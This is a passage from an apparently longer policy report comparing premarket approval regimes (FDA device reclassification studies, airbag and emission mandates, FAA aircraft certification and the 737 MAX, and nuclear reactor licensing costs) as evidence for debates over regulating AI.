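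Like the drug estimates, the $75 million includes the cost of clinical trials, its largest component. Companies might have run some of those trials without the rule.

### The first maker waits longest

Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School studied 30 years of FDA data on devices such as coronary stents and silicone breast implants. She found that the first maker of a new kind of device spent about 34% longer in the approval process than the first company to follow it, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The gap was a little over seven months, which implies about 28 months for the pioneer and 21 for the follower. Stern estimated that the extra wait cost the pioneer at least 7% of the product's expected lifetime revenue.

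A small company with little cash is less able to bear that wait. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. If 40% of followers were short of money, 19% to 30% of pioneers would be. Small firms may also avoid going first for other reasons, such as the expense of inventing something new. But any rule that discourages small firms affects much of the industry. In 2002, 3,725 of the 6,007 device firms under FDA regulation had fewer than 20 employees, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process* (2010).

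*Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* explains that Stern distinguished between uncertainty about how a new technology works and uncertainty about what an application should contain. She attributed the pioneers' delay mainly to uncertainty about applications. After the FDA published guidance on nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Reviewers may also have become faster with experience, so the guidance may not explain the whole drop. Still, her results suggest that a regulator can remove part of the delay without lowering its standards by saying early what evidence it wants.

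Europe has since tightened its device rules. Until 2026, the claim that the resulting delays reduced innovation relied largely on companies' own accounts of themselves, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. One of the new studies uses an economic model in which longer reviews leave less patent life. It estimates that three more years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it points to the same remedy as the research on cancer drugs, which is to restore the lost patent time without changing the evidence requirements.

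### How Rogers measured the effect of lighter rules

Rogers examined medical devices whose regulatory class changed between 1980 and 2015. He studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from class III to class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion devices. He also studied a larger group, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, that moved from class II to class I in 1996 and 1998.

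His main analysis excluded the device types that moved from class III to class II because a company petitioned for it. Patenting of those devices jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests that companies petitioned when they had something ready to sell. The FDA's own decisions were harder to predict. The agency took about ten years to move soft contact lenses, largely because the evidence was in manufacturers' confidential applications.

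Rogers compared the device types that the FDA moved with three control groups. The first contained types that treated similar conditions, such as the extended-wear lenses that stayed in class III. The second contained types that the FDA moved only after the period he studied. The third, which he preferred, matched each moved type with two others that had never moved and had similar records over the previous five years. He estimated the effect by subtracting the change in the controls from the change in the moved types. The moved types and the controls had followed similar trends in the decade before the FDA acted, which makes the comparison more credible.

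The table gives his results with the preferred control group. All figures are yearly averages for one device type.

| Outcome | Before the move | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| **Class III to II** | | |
| Patent filings | 8.25 | +11.62 |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.00 |
| New firms submitting a device | 0.07 | +0.42 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 |
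| **Class II to I** | | |
| Patent filings | 16.46 | +10.35 |
| New firms filing patents | 7.45 | +5.38 |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Reported deaths | 0.21 | −0.43 |

### From full approval to the lighter review

Moving device types from class III to class II raised patent filings by about 140% and device submissions by about 315%. The rate at which new firms entered rose by 600%, but from a very low base. A typical device type went from attracting one new firm every 14 years to about one every two years. Across all 12 types, that is roughly five additional firms a year.

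Submissions jumped immediately, partly because companies already had products ready or on sale in Europe. Patent filings, a better sign of new invention, rose gradually. Other inventors also cited the later patents more often, so companies do not seem to have simply filed more trivial ones.

Rogers found patents by searching for keywords, so his results included some that did not describe devices. When he used an AI model to filter these out, the estimated effect fell from 11.6 patents a year to 7.8. That was still an increase of roughly 155% over the filtered starting level of about five a year.

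The companies with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. This fits Stern's finding that review most burdens the firms least able to wait. Rogers also checked whether 20 new makers of spinal implants were subsidiaries of large companies, and found that only one was.

Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, discussed an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*. He accepted that classification decisions can have large effects on patents and market entry. But he doubted that the results apply to the rest of class III, because the devices the FDA chose to move were very different from those it kept there. The study is therefore strong evidence that requiring full approval held back innovation in those 12 device types, but much weaker evidence about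 what would happen if the FDA relaxed its rules for every high-risk device.

### From the lighter review to almost none

Moving devices from class II to class I had smaller effects. The number of new firms filing patents rose by 72%. Patent filings rose by about 63%, but that increase could have been due to chance when measured against the preferred control group. Rogers could not count new products because companies do not usually have to submit class I devices to the FDA.

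Rogers also reports that prices fell by 32%, a logarithmic figure that corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 27%. It measures what insurers paid for outpatient procedures using the devices, because he had no suitable data on the prices of the devices themselves. When human experts matched devices to procedures instead of an AI model, the fall was about 13%.

The price result covers 15 device types, ten of them laboratory or blood tests, linked to only 12 billing codes. Rogers chose the main control procedures for their similar prices, whether or not they were tests, so a general change in what insurers paid for laboratory work could explain some of the fall in prices. The entry of more firms plausibly lowered prices, but the size of that effect is uncertain.

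### What happened to patients

After the move to class I, reports of hospitalisation increased for both groups, but much less for the devices that moved. The fall of 1.77 is relative to the other group, since reports averaged only 0.14 a year before the move. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been.

Fiedler pointed out that the increase likely came from a change in the FDA's database, which began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many of these devices moved to class I. Earlier similarities between the two groups may therefore be weak evidence of how their reports would have compared under the new system.

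Rogers has since answered part of this criticism. Serious reports from people other than manufacturers also fell, although the 1996 change did not affect them in the same way. From about seven years after the move, recalls were about half as common as in the control group. But recall records begin only in 2000, so nobody can check whether the groups had similar recall rates before the rules changed. On this evidence, dropping the review is unlikely to have made these low-risk devices much less safe, but it is less certain that they became safer.

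The move from class III to class II looks worse. Reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year for each device type, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths also rose, though the evidence is weaker. Rogers concludes in the summary that severe events did not increase, because the combined count of serious events showed no statistically reliable rise. Companies were probably selling more of these devices, so more reports need not mean more danger for each patient. Rogers could link only three of the 12 device types to medical procedures, too few to show whether the danger to each patient rose.

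For each device type moved to class II, his rough cost-benefit calculation weighs $10.9 million a year in deaths and hospital stays against $32 million in benefits from new patents. He assumes that 20% of a patent's market value is a gain to society and that the rest comes at competitors' expense. Fiedler questioned that percentage and asked about research costs. If the true share were below about 7%, the costs would exceed the benefits. The calculation also leaves out some benefits, including patents held by private companies.

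Extending such estimates to other devices is riskier. The FDA had picked the devices in Rogers's sample partly because they had caused few injuries, so their results are a poor guide to more dangerous ones. In earlier slides, Rogers calculated that moving every class II device to class I would be worth $132 billion a year, or 77% of the device market. In a 2023 summary, he put the possible gain at up to $55 billion, and the 2025 paper repeats neither figure.

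### Liability in place of review

Rogers argues that devices might become safer after a regulator stops reviewing them because manufacturers have more to fear from lawsuits. Before 1996, courts often blocked injury claims over class II devices because the FDA had cleared them. Makers of class I devices had no such defence, so moving a device to class I removed the review but exposed its maker to liability for any harm it caused.

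If Rogers is right, companies with more to lose should have responded more strongly. He found that large firms became much more likely to file patents mentioning safety, and that serious injuries fell less among small firms. A company with few assets can avoid paying most of a large damages award by going bankrupt, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful. Rogers suggests requiring such firms to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check the firms' precautions.

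In 2015 the FDA moved over 200 more device types from class II to class I. Most of their makers could already be sued, so the change removed the review without adding liability. Rogers found no significant change in injuries or recalls, while the number of new firms filing patents nearly doubled within two years.

The timing of the 1990s changes complicates his explanation. The Supreme Court weakened the defence for class II devices generally in 1996, so makers of the types that moved in 1998 would have faced much of the extra liability anyway. Any improvement in those devices may show that lawsuits encourage safety, but ending the review can't account for all of it.

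Devices that moved from class III to class II mostly kept their legal protection, and their safety did not improve. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that full approval blocks many injury claims under state law, so a company with an approved class III device faces a demanding regulator but less risk from lawsuits.

### Why a product's age matters

Rogers also found better safety results for older types of device. He measured a type's age from its first known study, patent or FDA submission, and compared it with the change in the share of injury reports that were serious. Once doctors and manufacturers have seen how a product fails, a regulator can write standards to prevent those failures and learns less from reviewing each new version.

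For moves from class III to class II, the estimated effect on safety was harmful for device types younger than about 30 years and beneficial for older ones. Each additional year of age lowered the estimated change in the serious share by about half a percentage point, so relaxing the rules would raise the share by about ten points for a 10-year-old type and lower it by about five points for a 40-year-old type. For moves from class II to class I, the turning point was about 63 years.

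Neither number is precise enough to write into law. The 30-year figure comes from only 25 device types, including some whose makers had petitioned for the change, and the relationship behind the 63-year figure was weaker. But the general pattern makes sense, and it is a reason for caution with young products such as frontier AI models.

Among devices moved out of class III, patenting rose most for the younger types. Lighter rules therefore encouraged innovation most in the products where they also carried the most risk.

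### A hip implant that passed the lighter review

Rogers cites Stryker's billion-dollar hip implant settlement of 2014 as an example of what liability can cost a device maker. The FDA had cleared the implants through the 510(k) process, without the clinical trials that full approval normally requires. Metal parts could corrode where the implant's neck joined its stem, damaging the surrounding tissue, and Stryker recalled the implants in 2012.

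Surgeons had been replacing hips for decades, so the product was mature in Rogers's sense. But the separate metal neck was newer, and it could fail in a way that older one-piece stems could not. Comparing a device with an older one can miss a danger that the older one never had. Stryker was also a large company with a lot to lose. Lawsuits made it pay for the harm, but the threat of them did not prevent it.

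One faulty implant doesn't overturn an average across many device types. Makower and colleagues cite a study in which 99.6% of devices cleared or approved between 2004 and 2009 had never had the most serious kind of recall. But that figure is a share of devices rather than patients, and a fault in one popular implant can injure far more people than faults in several rarely used products. Full approval might not have caught this implant's fault either, because corrosion can take years to cause symptoms and a short trial could have ended before they appeared.

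## Airbags, emission limits and the carmakers' forecasts

American carmakers made three warnings about new rules, and each turned out to be partly right. They said that airbags would cost too much, that customers would refuse to pay for them, and that nobody could meet the 1970 emission limits on time.

### Who checks a new car

The United States regulates car safety through a testing mandate. A carmaker tests its design, certifies its own compliance with federal safety standards and starts selling. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later buys some cars, tests them and can order a recall. Europe requires premarket approval, so a national authority must approve each type of car before its maker can sell it.

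Emissions are an exception. An American maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling a model, though the EPA relies largely on the maker's own tests. Neither the American nor the European system stopped Volkswagen from selling diesel cars for years with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test.

American carmakers did not have to wait for a safety review, so their dispute over airbags was about what the standard required, how much it would cost and whether customers would accept it.

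### Thirty years of argument about airbags

The government required seat belts in all new cars from the late 1960s, but few people wore them. In 1969 it proposed adding "passive restraints", which work without any action by the occupant, mainly airbags and automatic belts attached to the door. Carmakers argued that airbags were unproven and that customers would balk at the cost, and Lee Iacocca of Ford raised the matter with President Nixon in 1971, according to Retro Report, a documentary producer.

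The rule then changed with almost every administration. The Supreme Court counted about 60 official notices on it in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983).

| Year | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1972 | NHTSA requires passive restraints in cars built after August 1975 |
| 1976 | The Transportation Secretary suspends the requirement, fearing public resistance |
| 1977 | His successor restores it, for all cars by the 1984 model year |
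| 1981 | NHTSA repeals it |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court rules the repeal arbitrary |
| 1984 | A new rule requires airbags, automatic belts or an equivalent in all cars by the 1990 model year |
| 1991 | Congress requires airbags in all cars built from September 1997 and light trucks from September 1998 |

The fear of public resistance in 1976 had some basis. Most makers had complied with a temporary version of the rule by installing a device that stopped a car from starting until the belts were fastened. Drivers disliked it so much that Congress banned any requirement for it in 1974.

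NHTSA explained the 1981 repeal by pointing to the industry's plans. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 they planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, most of which owners could detach and leave off. The agency concluded that the rule would cost about $1 billion and might protect hardly anyone. The Supreme Court held unanimously that if detachable belts were the problem, the agency should have considered requiring airbags, which NHTSA still thought effective. According to a Justice Department brief, after the ruling the government required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986.

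### What the makers said airbags would cost

*Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Abeles, Burke and colleagues, 2004) collected the airbag cost forecasts made between 1976 and 1982. In 2002 dollars, the industry's forecasts averaged $1,032 per car, while those of NHTSA, insurers and others averaged $474. Engineers working for NHTSA later took apart a 2000 Ford Taurus and estimated that its two front airbags cost the buyer no more than about $389. The industry's average forecast was more than two and a half times that estimate. The comparison is approximate because some forecasts covered only the driver's airbag.

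The makers' forecasts depended heavily on how many airbags they assumed they would produce.

| Assumed production | Ford's estimate | General Motors' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every car | $419 | $344 |
| 787,000 (Ford) or 750,000 (GM) | $1,025 | $907 |
| 200,000 (Ford) or 400,000 (GM) | $1,476 | $1,036 |

Both companies came close to the later cost when they assumed that nearly every car would have airbags. They had some reason to assume fewer, since the rule also allowed automatic belts and a maker that chose airbags could not count on large orders. But Ford's estimate fell by more than half when it assumed airbags in its full output, about 1.3 million cars in 1982, instead of in 787,000 cars. Airbag suppliers told Congress in 1979 that most of the savings came at much lower volumes. They expected the driver's airbag and inflator to cost 62% less at 100,000 units than at 13,000,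 and 75% less at 900,000. Abeles and colleagues concluded that the industry sometimes intentionally overestimated costs by assuming low production and using unusual accounting.

The makers could not have foreseen all the later savings. One supplier said the price of a basic module (the bag, its inflator and cover) fell from over $200 to under $50 in 15 years, partly because inflators improved. Makers also replaced three or four mechanical crash sensors with a single electronic one.

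### Whether customers would pay

The warning about customers was accurate in the 1970s. General Motors offered airbags as an option on some 1974 to 1976 models and sold about 10,000 cars with them, although it had the equipment to make more than 100,000. Dealers blamed the price of $225 to $315. The company also did little to market the airbags.

By the early 1990s the warning was wrong. Estimates of what buyers would pay for a driver's airbag rose from $331 in 1991 to $512 in 1994. Detroit's three big makers sold nearly two million cars with airbags in the 1990 model year, before Congress made airbags compulsory. However, the 1984 rule already required some kind of passive restraint, and buyers disliked automatic belts. Abeles and colleagues found that models gained about 1,000 sales on average when airbags became standard, while all models lost about 2,250 on average. Airbags may not have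 caused the gain, because General Motors, for one, gave priority to new and redesigned models, which may have sold better anyway. But there is no sign in these figures that the added cost drove buyers away.

Without a mandate, airbags might have spread the way anti-lock brakes did. No rule required those brakes, and by 2001 carmakers were fitting them to fewer than 70% of Detroit's cars and about half of Japanese ones. Rising demand might eventually have put airbags in most cars, but probably not in the cheapest.

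### How many lives airbags saved

NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,790 lives in 2017 and seat belts 14,955. In 1977 the agency had predicted that passive restraints would prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, so its forecast was also much too high for airbags alone. But that forecast included automatic belts, and the agency made it when few people wore ordinary ones. In the 1980s, with the carmakers' support, states began requiring people to wear belts, which left fewer deaths for airbags to prevent.

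NHTSA estimated that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts (*Safety Standards Make an Impact*, The Regulatory Review, 2015). This estimate includes lives saved by technologies that carmakers would have adopted without a rule.

Sam Peltzman, who had blamed the 1962 drug law for the whole fall in new medicines, argued in 1975 that safety rules for cars had saved no lives overall. He thought drivers who felt better protected drove more dangerously, so fewer people died inside cars but more pedestrians were killed. Estimates like NHTSA's could miss such an effect because they measure how well a device protects people in a crash, not whether it leads to more crashes.

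Later studies give his claim limited support. Steven Peterson, George Hoffer and Edward Millner found in 1995 that injury claims rose after car models gained airbags, and that drivers of such cars in Virginia seemed more aggressive. But aggressive drivers may have been more likely to choose those cars, and airbags themselves cause some minor injuries. In a 2003 study of seat-belt laws across the United States, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than NHTSA had assumed, and found no significant evidence that it made people drive carelessly.

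Even if airbags save lives, they may cost more than they are worth. *Airbag benefits, airbag costs* (Evans, 2004) estimated that a driver's airbag cost twice as much as it saved and a passenger's more than eight times as much. Leonard Evans, who had long been a researcher at General Motors, valued each life at just under $1 million, mostly for the work the person would have done. Many government analyses use higher figures, based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. If his other numbers are right, a driver's airbag is worth its cost once a life is valued at about $2 million, but a passenger's only at about $8 million. The Transportation Department used $3 million in 2002 and $5.8 million in 2008, and at either value the mandate would have been worth its cost for drivers but not for passengers.

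### What the makers got right about danger

Carmakers had also worried about being sued over airbags that injured people in moderate crashes. An airbag has to inflate before the person moves forward, so its surface can travel at about 150 miles an hour. Specialists had written about the danger to children since the 1970s, according to Evans.

The Los Angeles Times' *Air Bags Put Women At Risk, Data Show* reported in 1996 that airbags had killed 18 drivers in low-speed crashes they should have survived. Fifteen were women between 4 feet 8 inches and 5 feet 5 inches. In November 1996, NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,500 drivers and 164 passengers, while passenger airbags had killed children in 31 crashes. By these figures, airbags had saved about 80 drivers for each driver killed, but only about five passengers for each child killed.

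The official crash test was partly responsible. It used an unbelted dummy in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier, so carmakers needed airbags powerful enough to stop an unbelted adult. The test did not measure the danger to a child sitting close to the dashboard. This supports the objection that lawmakers may write rules before they know what to measure.

The government first warned people to put children in the back seat, and in 1995 it allowed switches to turn off passenger airbags in vehicles without a suitable back seat. In 1997 it let carmakers use a gentler test, and most reduced the force of their airbags from the 1998 model year. Child passengers' risk of death in a frontal crash was 45% lower with the new airbags than with the first generation. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* attributes more than 290 deaths since 1990 to airbags, nearly 90% of them in vehicles built before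 1998. The agency confirmed only one such death in 2008.

The long dispute therefore did both harm and good. The 1977 rule would probably have put airbags in few cars even if it had survived, because makers planned to meet it almost entirely with automatic belts. A rule requiring airbags in the early 1980s would have saved many drivers, but those early airbags would also have killed children, whose parents had not yet learned to seat them in the back.

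### The emission limits of 1970

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut new cars' emissions of hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90% by the 1975 model year, and of nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. Congress set these limits before anyone had a proven way to meet them in mass production, an approach known as "technology-forcing". Iacocca warned that the bill could stop Ford from making cars after the start of 1975. General Motors said in 1972 that having to put catalytic converters on all its 1975 models might halt production.

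A catalytic converter passes exhaust over metals such as platinum, which help turn carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. General Motors fitted converters to nearly all its American cars for 1975, and production continued. Because the converter cleaned the exhaust after it left the engine, engineers could tune engines for better fuel economy. Honda met the original 1975 limits without a converter by redesigning how its small engines burned fuel.

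The carmakers were right about the deadlines, however. The EPA granted an extra year in 1973, and further postponements followed. The full cut in hydrocarbons took effect with 1980 models and the cut in carbon monoxide with 1981 models. In 1977 Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides, and carmakers did not have to reach the original target until the 1990s. The 1975 cars met easier interim limits, which does not prove that the industry could have met the original limits that year.

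Still, carmakers adopted converters within five years of the law, while the airbag mandate took almost three decades. One reason is that Congress wrote the emission limits and dates into the statute. Abeles and colleagues explain that the EPA could delay them by only a year, and only for makers that had tried in good faith to comply. Congress left the airbag rule to the Transportation Department, so the industry had reason to keep fighting it and wait for the next secretary.

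### The Porter hypothesis

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991 that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovate, and that the gains may exceed the cost of complying. In 1995, he and Claas van der Linde developed the argument, writing that companies overlook profitable improvements because managers have limited time and information, and that pollution is often a sign of wasted materials. In their view, a good rule sets a goal but lets companies choose the method, gives them time to comply, and leaves little uncertainty about what will come next.

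Economists distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that rules prompt some innovation, from a strong version, that rules make companies more profitable than they would otherwise be. Catalytic converters and cheaper airbag sensors fit the weak version but do not establish the strong one, because the engineers who worked on them might otherwise have invented something more valuable.

Karen Palmer, Wallace Oates and Paul Portney made that objection in 1995. They doubted that companies routinely miss profitable ideas until a regulator intervenes, and calculated that savings offset less than 2% of American spending on pollution control. That figure included only the savings that companies reported, so it could have missed slower gains from new products.

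Larger studies mostly support the weak version. Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer (1997) found that American industries spent more on research after their compliance costs rose, but did not file more patents. Paul Lanoie and colleagues (2011) surveyed about 4,200 facilities in seven countries and found that stricter rules led to more environmental research, which improved business results, but not enough to cover the cost of the rules. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reached a similar conclusion in a 2017 review of the evidence. They compared the costs only with the gains to the regulated companies, and a rule can still be worthwhile if cleaner air benefits everyone else by more than those companies lose.

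The airbag rule complicates Porter's advice to let companies choose how to meet a standard. Elizabeth Dole, the Transportation Secretary in 1984, refused to make airbags the only option, partly because that could "unnecessarily stifle innovation" in other devices. Carmakers used this freedom to install millions of automatic belts, which customers disliked and carmakers soon abandoned. Abeles and colleagues argue that requiring airbags alone from the start would have made them cheaper sooner, because carmakers would have produced more of them. This is easier to see now than in 1970, when nobody knew which device would work best.

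### How often forecasts of cost are too high

One famous dispute is too little evidence to judge whether forecasts are usually wrong. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared predicted with actual costs for 25 environmental and workplace safety rules. The predictions of total cost were too high for 12 rules and too low for six. Most other surveys have found the same tendency to overestimate.

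Unexpected inventions explain some of the overestimates. Officials may also weaken a rule after its cost is estimated, or publish the highest plausible figure. Companies have reason to correct a regulator's estimate if it is too low, but little reason if it is too high. Harrington and colleagues also found that rules often cost less than expected because they reduced pollution by less than expected, so the forecast benefits were probably too high as well.

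Forecasts can also be too high most of the time without being biased. Suppose nine of ten rules cost $80 million each and the tenth costs $280 million, and nobody can tell beforehand which will cost more. The average is $100 million. An analyst who predicts $100 million for every rule will be right about the total but too high nine times out of ten.

Most of these comparisons test estimates by regulators, who have less reason than companies to exaggerate costs. Evidence about industries' forecasts comes mainly from individual disputes, and researchers may have chosen some of those because the industry's forecast was so wrong. The airbag figures are a reason to ask what a company has assumed about production and competing technologies before accepting or dismissing its estimate.

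## Aircraft and nuclear reactors, two products licensed before use

New types of aircraft and new nuclear reactors both need premarket approval, and both sides of the argument over AI rules cite these industries. Amodei chose the FAA as the model for an AI agency, while opponents of licensing can point out that American utilities ordered no reactors for about 30 years after 1978. Airliners became far safer under premarket approval and makers kept improving them, but American reactors became too expensive for most utilities to build. Approval alone therefore cannot explain the difference.

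### How an aircraft wins its certificate

FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases.

1. The maker describes the aircraft to the FAA and applies for two approvals, a type certificate for the design and a production certificate for the factory.
2. The FAA sets the "certification basis", the list of rules the design must meet, and adds special conditions for unusual features.
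3. The maker proposes a test, analysis or inspection to show compliance with each rule, and the FAA reviews the plan.
4. The maker sets up its quality system, and the FAA audits it.
5. The maker tests the aircraft on the ground and in the air, while the FAA inspects prototypes and oversees the flight tests.
6. The FAA issues the type certificate.
7. The FAA issues the production certificate, and mass production can begin.

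Certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years, and certifying a modified one usually takes three to five, according to the FAA. European regulators set a five-year period for certifying a large aircraft and can extend it, according to EASA's *Aircraft certification*. Manufacturers would need much of that time for design and testing anyway, so it is hard to tell how much delay and cost the rules themselves add.

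The FAA also delegates some of the checks to the staff of manufacturers such as Boeing, under a programme that Congress mandated, Good Morning America reported. These employees know the design better than an outsider could, but the company they are checking pays their salaries.

Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of being killed fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. The share of that fall due to rules is hard to measure, because every major country required airliners to be certified, which leaves no unregulated group for comparison. Engines also became more reliable and pilots began training in realistic simulators, improvements that airlines had their own reasons to want. Some rules probably led airlines to install safety equipment sooner. After a TWA jet flew into a Virginia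 mountain in December 1974, for example, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with MCAS, software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes a false reading set it off repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

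Delegating work to Boeing employees did not alert the FAA to the danger. According to Business Jet Traveler, a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA raised concerns inside the company in 2016 about repeated MCAS activation but did not pass them on to the agency. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and Boeing did not tell the FAA.

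The FAA also made mistakes. Its managers overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The agency had spent five years on the certification, and its pilots had taken part in flight tests of MCAS. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix, yet the agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

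The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed the Boeing 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the aircraft had been "compliant and not safe", so a longer review under the same rules might also have missed the fault.

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars, and in January 2020 the company expected the grounding to cost more than $18 billion. The prospect of such losses did not prevent the mistake, just as the threat of lawsuits did not prevent Stryker's faulty hip implant.

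The FAA has since given delegated employees a protected way to speak to its officials. Stricter oversight only partly explains the slow certification of Boeing's next models. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reported that two of the three delayed models had problems with their engine de-icing systems. The FAA plans to simplify its standards for large aircraft so that new designs need fewer exemptions and special conditions.

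### Small aircraft

The complaint that certification and lawsuits hold back new products is stronger for small private aircraft than for airliners. An airliner's manufacturer can spread the cost of approval over thousands of expensive jets, while the maker of a four-seat plane may sell only a few hundred. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 general aviation aircraft (those outside the airlines and the military) in 1978, but only 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability.

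Recession, fuel prices and a large supply of used planes also reduced demand in those years. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended makers' liability for most accidents in small aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed production two years later, which suggests that liability had mattered, but the industry's shipments never again came close to their 1978 level.

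The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that an aircraft became about 14% less likely to have an accident once its maker's liability expired. Owners seem to have flown less and taken more precautions once they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Rogers found some evidence of the opposite effect in medical devices, where makers seemed to become more careful once patients could sue them. The difference makes sense because a pilot can do far more to prevent an accident than a patient with an implant can.

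Amateur-built aircraft do not need a type certificate, so their accident record gives a rough idea of how safe aircraft are without one. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that in 2011 they made up nearly 10% of the American general aviation fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents. Their owners fly differently and often build only one plane, so the lack of a certificate explains at most part of their higher share of fatal accidents.

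The FAA has relaxed its requirements for small aircraft twice in recent years. In 2017 it replaced many detailed design rules with broader safety goals, which makers can meet by following industry standards. In 2025 it widened the "light-sport" category, whose makers declare their own compliance, much as American carmakers do. It is too early to know what the second change has done to sales or safety.

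### The claim that licensing stopped reactors

Critics have objected to nuclear licensing since the commercial industry began. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) quotes a federal commissioner who worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". In May 2025 President Trump accused the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) of "throttling nuclear power development". Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest American operator of nuclear plants, called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

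Licensing slowed down. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970. One reason was that the regulator's caseload grew sixfold during the 1960s while its staff grew by half. In 1971 a court ruling that required environmental reviews added about two years to pending decisions. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, in which part of a reactor core melted, the NRC stopped issuing operating licences until the following February and tightened its rules. Beaver Valley 1 in Pennsylvania had gone from construction permit to operating licence in six years, while its sister unit, begun in 1974, took 13 years.

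Licensing is harder to blame for the failure of the industry's attempted revival in the 2000s. The NRC hired about 900 more people to prepare for the revival, and by 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Then the recession reduced demand for electricity, and shale gas made gas-fired power cheap. The NRC licensed several reactors that nobody built. Utilities started building four and finished two, Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia.

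### What reactors cost

The costs below exclude interest and come from *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), published by IFP, a think tank that favours faster construction.

| American reactors | Cost per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars |
|---|---|
| Begun in the late 1960s | $1,000 or less |
| Begun ten years later | About $9,000 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, finished in 2023 and 2024 | About $6,000 |

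Interest nearly doubled Vogtle's cost. Delay is expensive for a reactor because the owner borrows billions of dollars and earns nothing until the plant runs.

In most industries, costs fall with experience. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines 107 American plants and finds that the cost per kilowatt more than doubled each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. The average could have hidden savings on individual designs, so the paper also examines the four most-built standard designs separately. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

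### How much of the increase was regulation?

Eash-Gates and colleagues examined detailed cost accounts for a single reactor design between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase in cost. This fits the claim that paperwork and inspections drove up costs, but bad management could also explain it.

To separate the causes, the researchers modelled the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell that keeps a plant's radioactive material inside after an accident. The building's cost per kilowatt, excluding indirect costs, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

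| Cause of the increase | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Safety staff and procedures interrupting construction | 30% |
| Other declines in productivity on site | 40% |
| Changes to the design and to building methods | 30% |

The first row is probably an underestimate of regulation's total effect, because some design changes also served safety and constant inspection may have lowered morale and so productivity. The largest design change was a steel shell five times as thick, which Westinghouse needed for a cooling system that works without operators. That made the plant safer, but it was also part of the company's effort to simplify its design. IFP applies the 30% to whole plants, but the containment building accounted for only 3% to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, so the figure does not necessarily hold for the rest of the plant.

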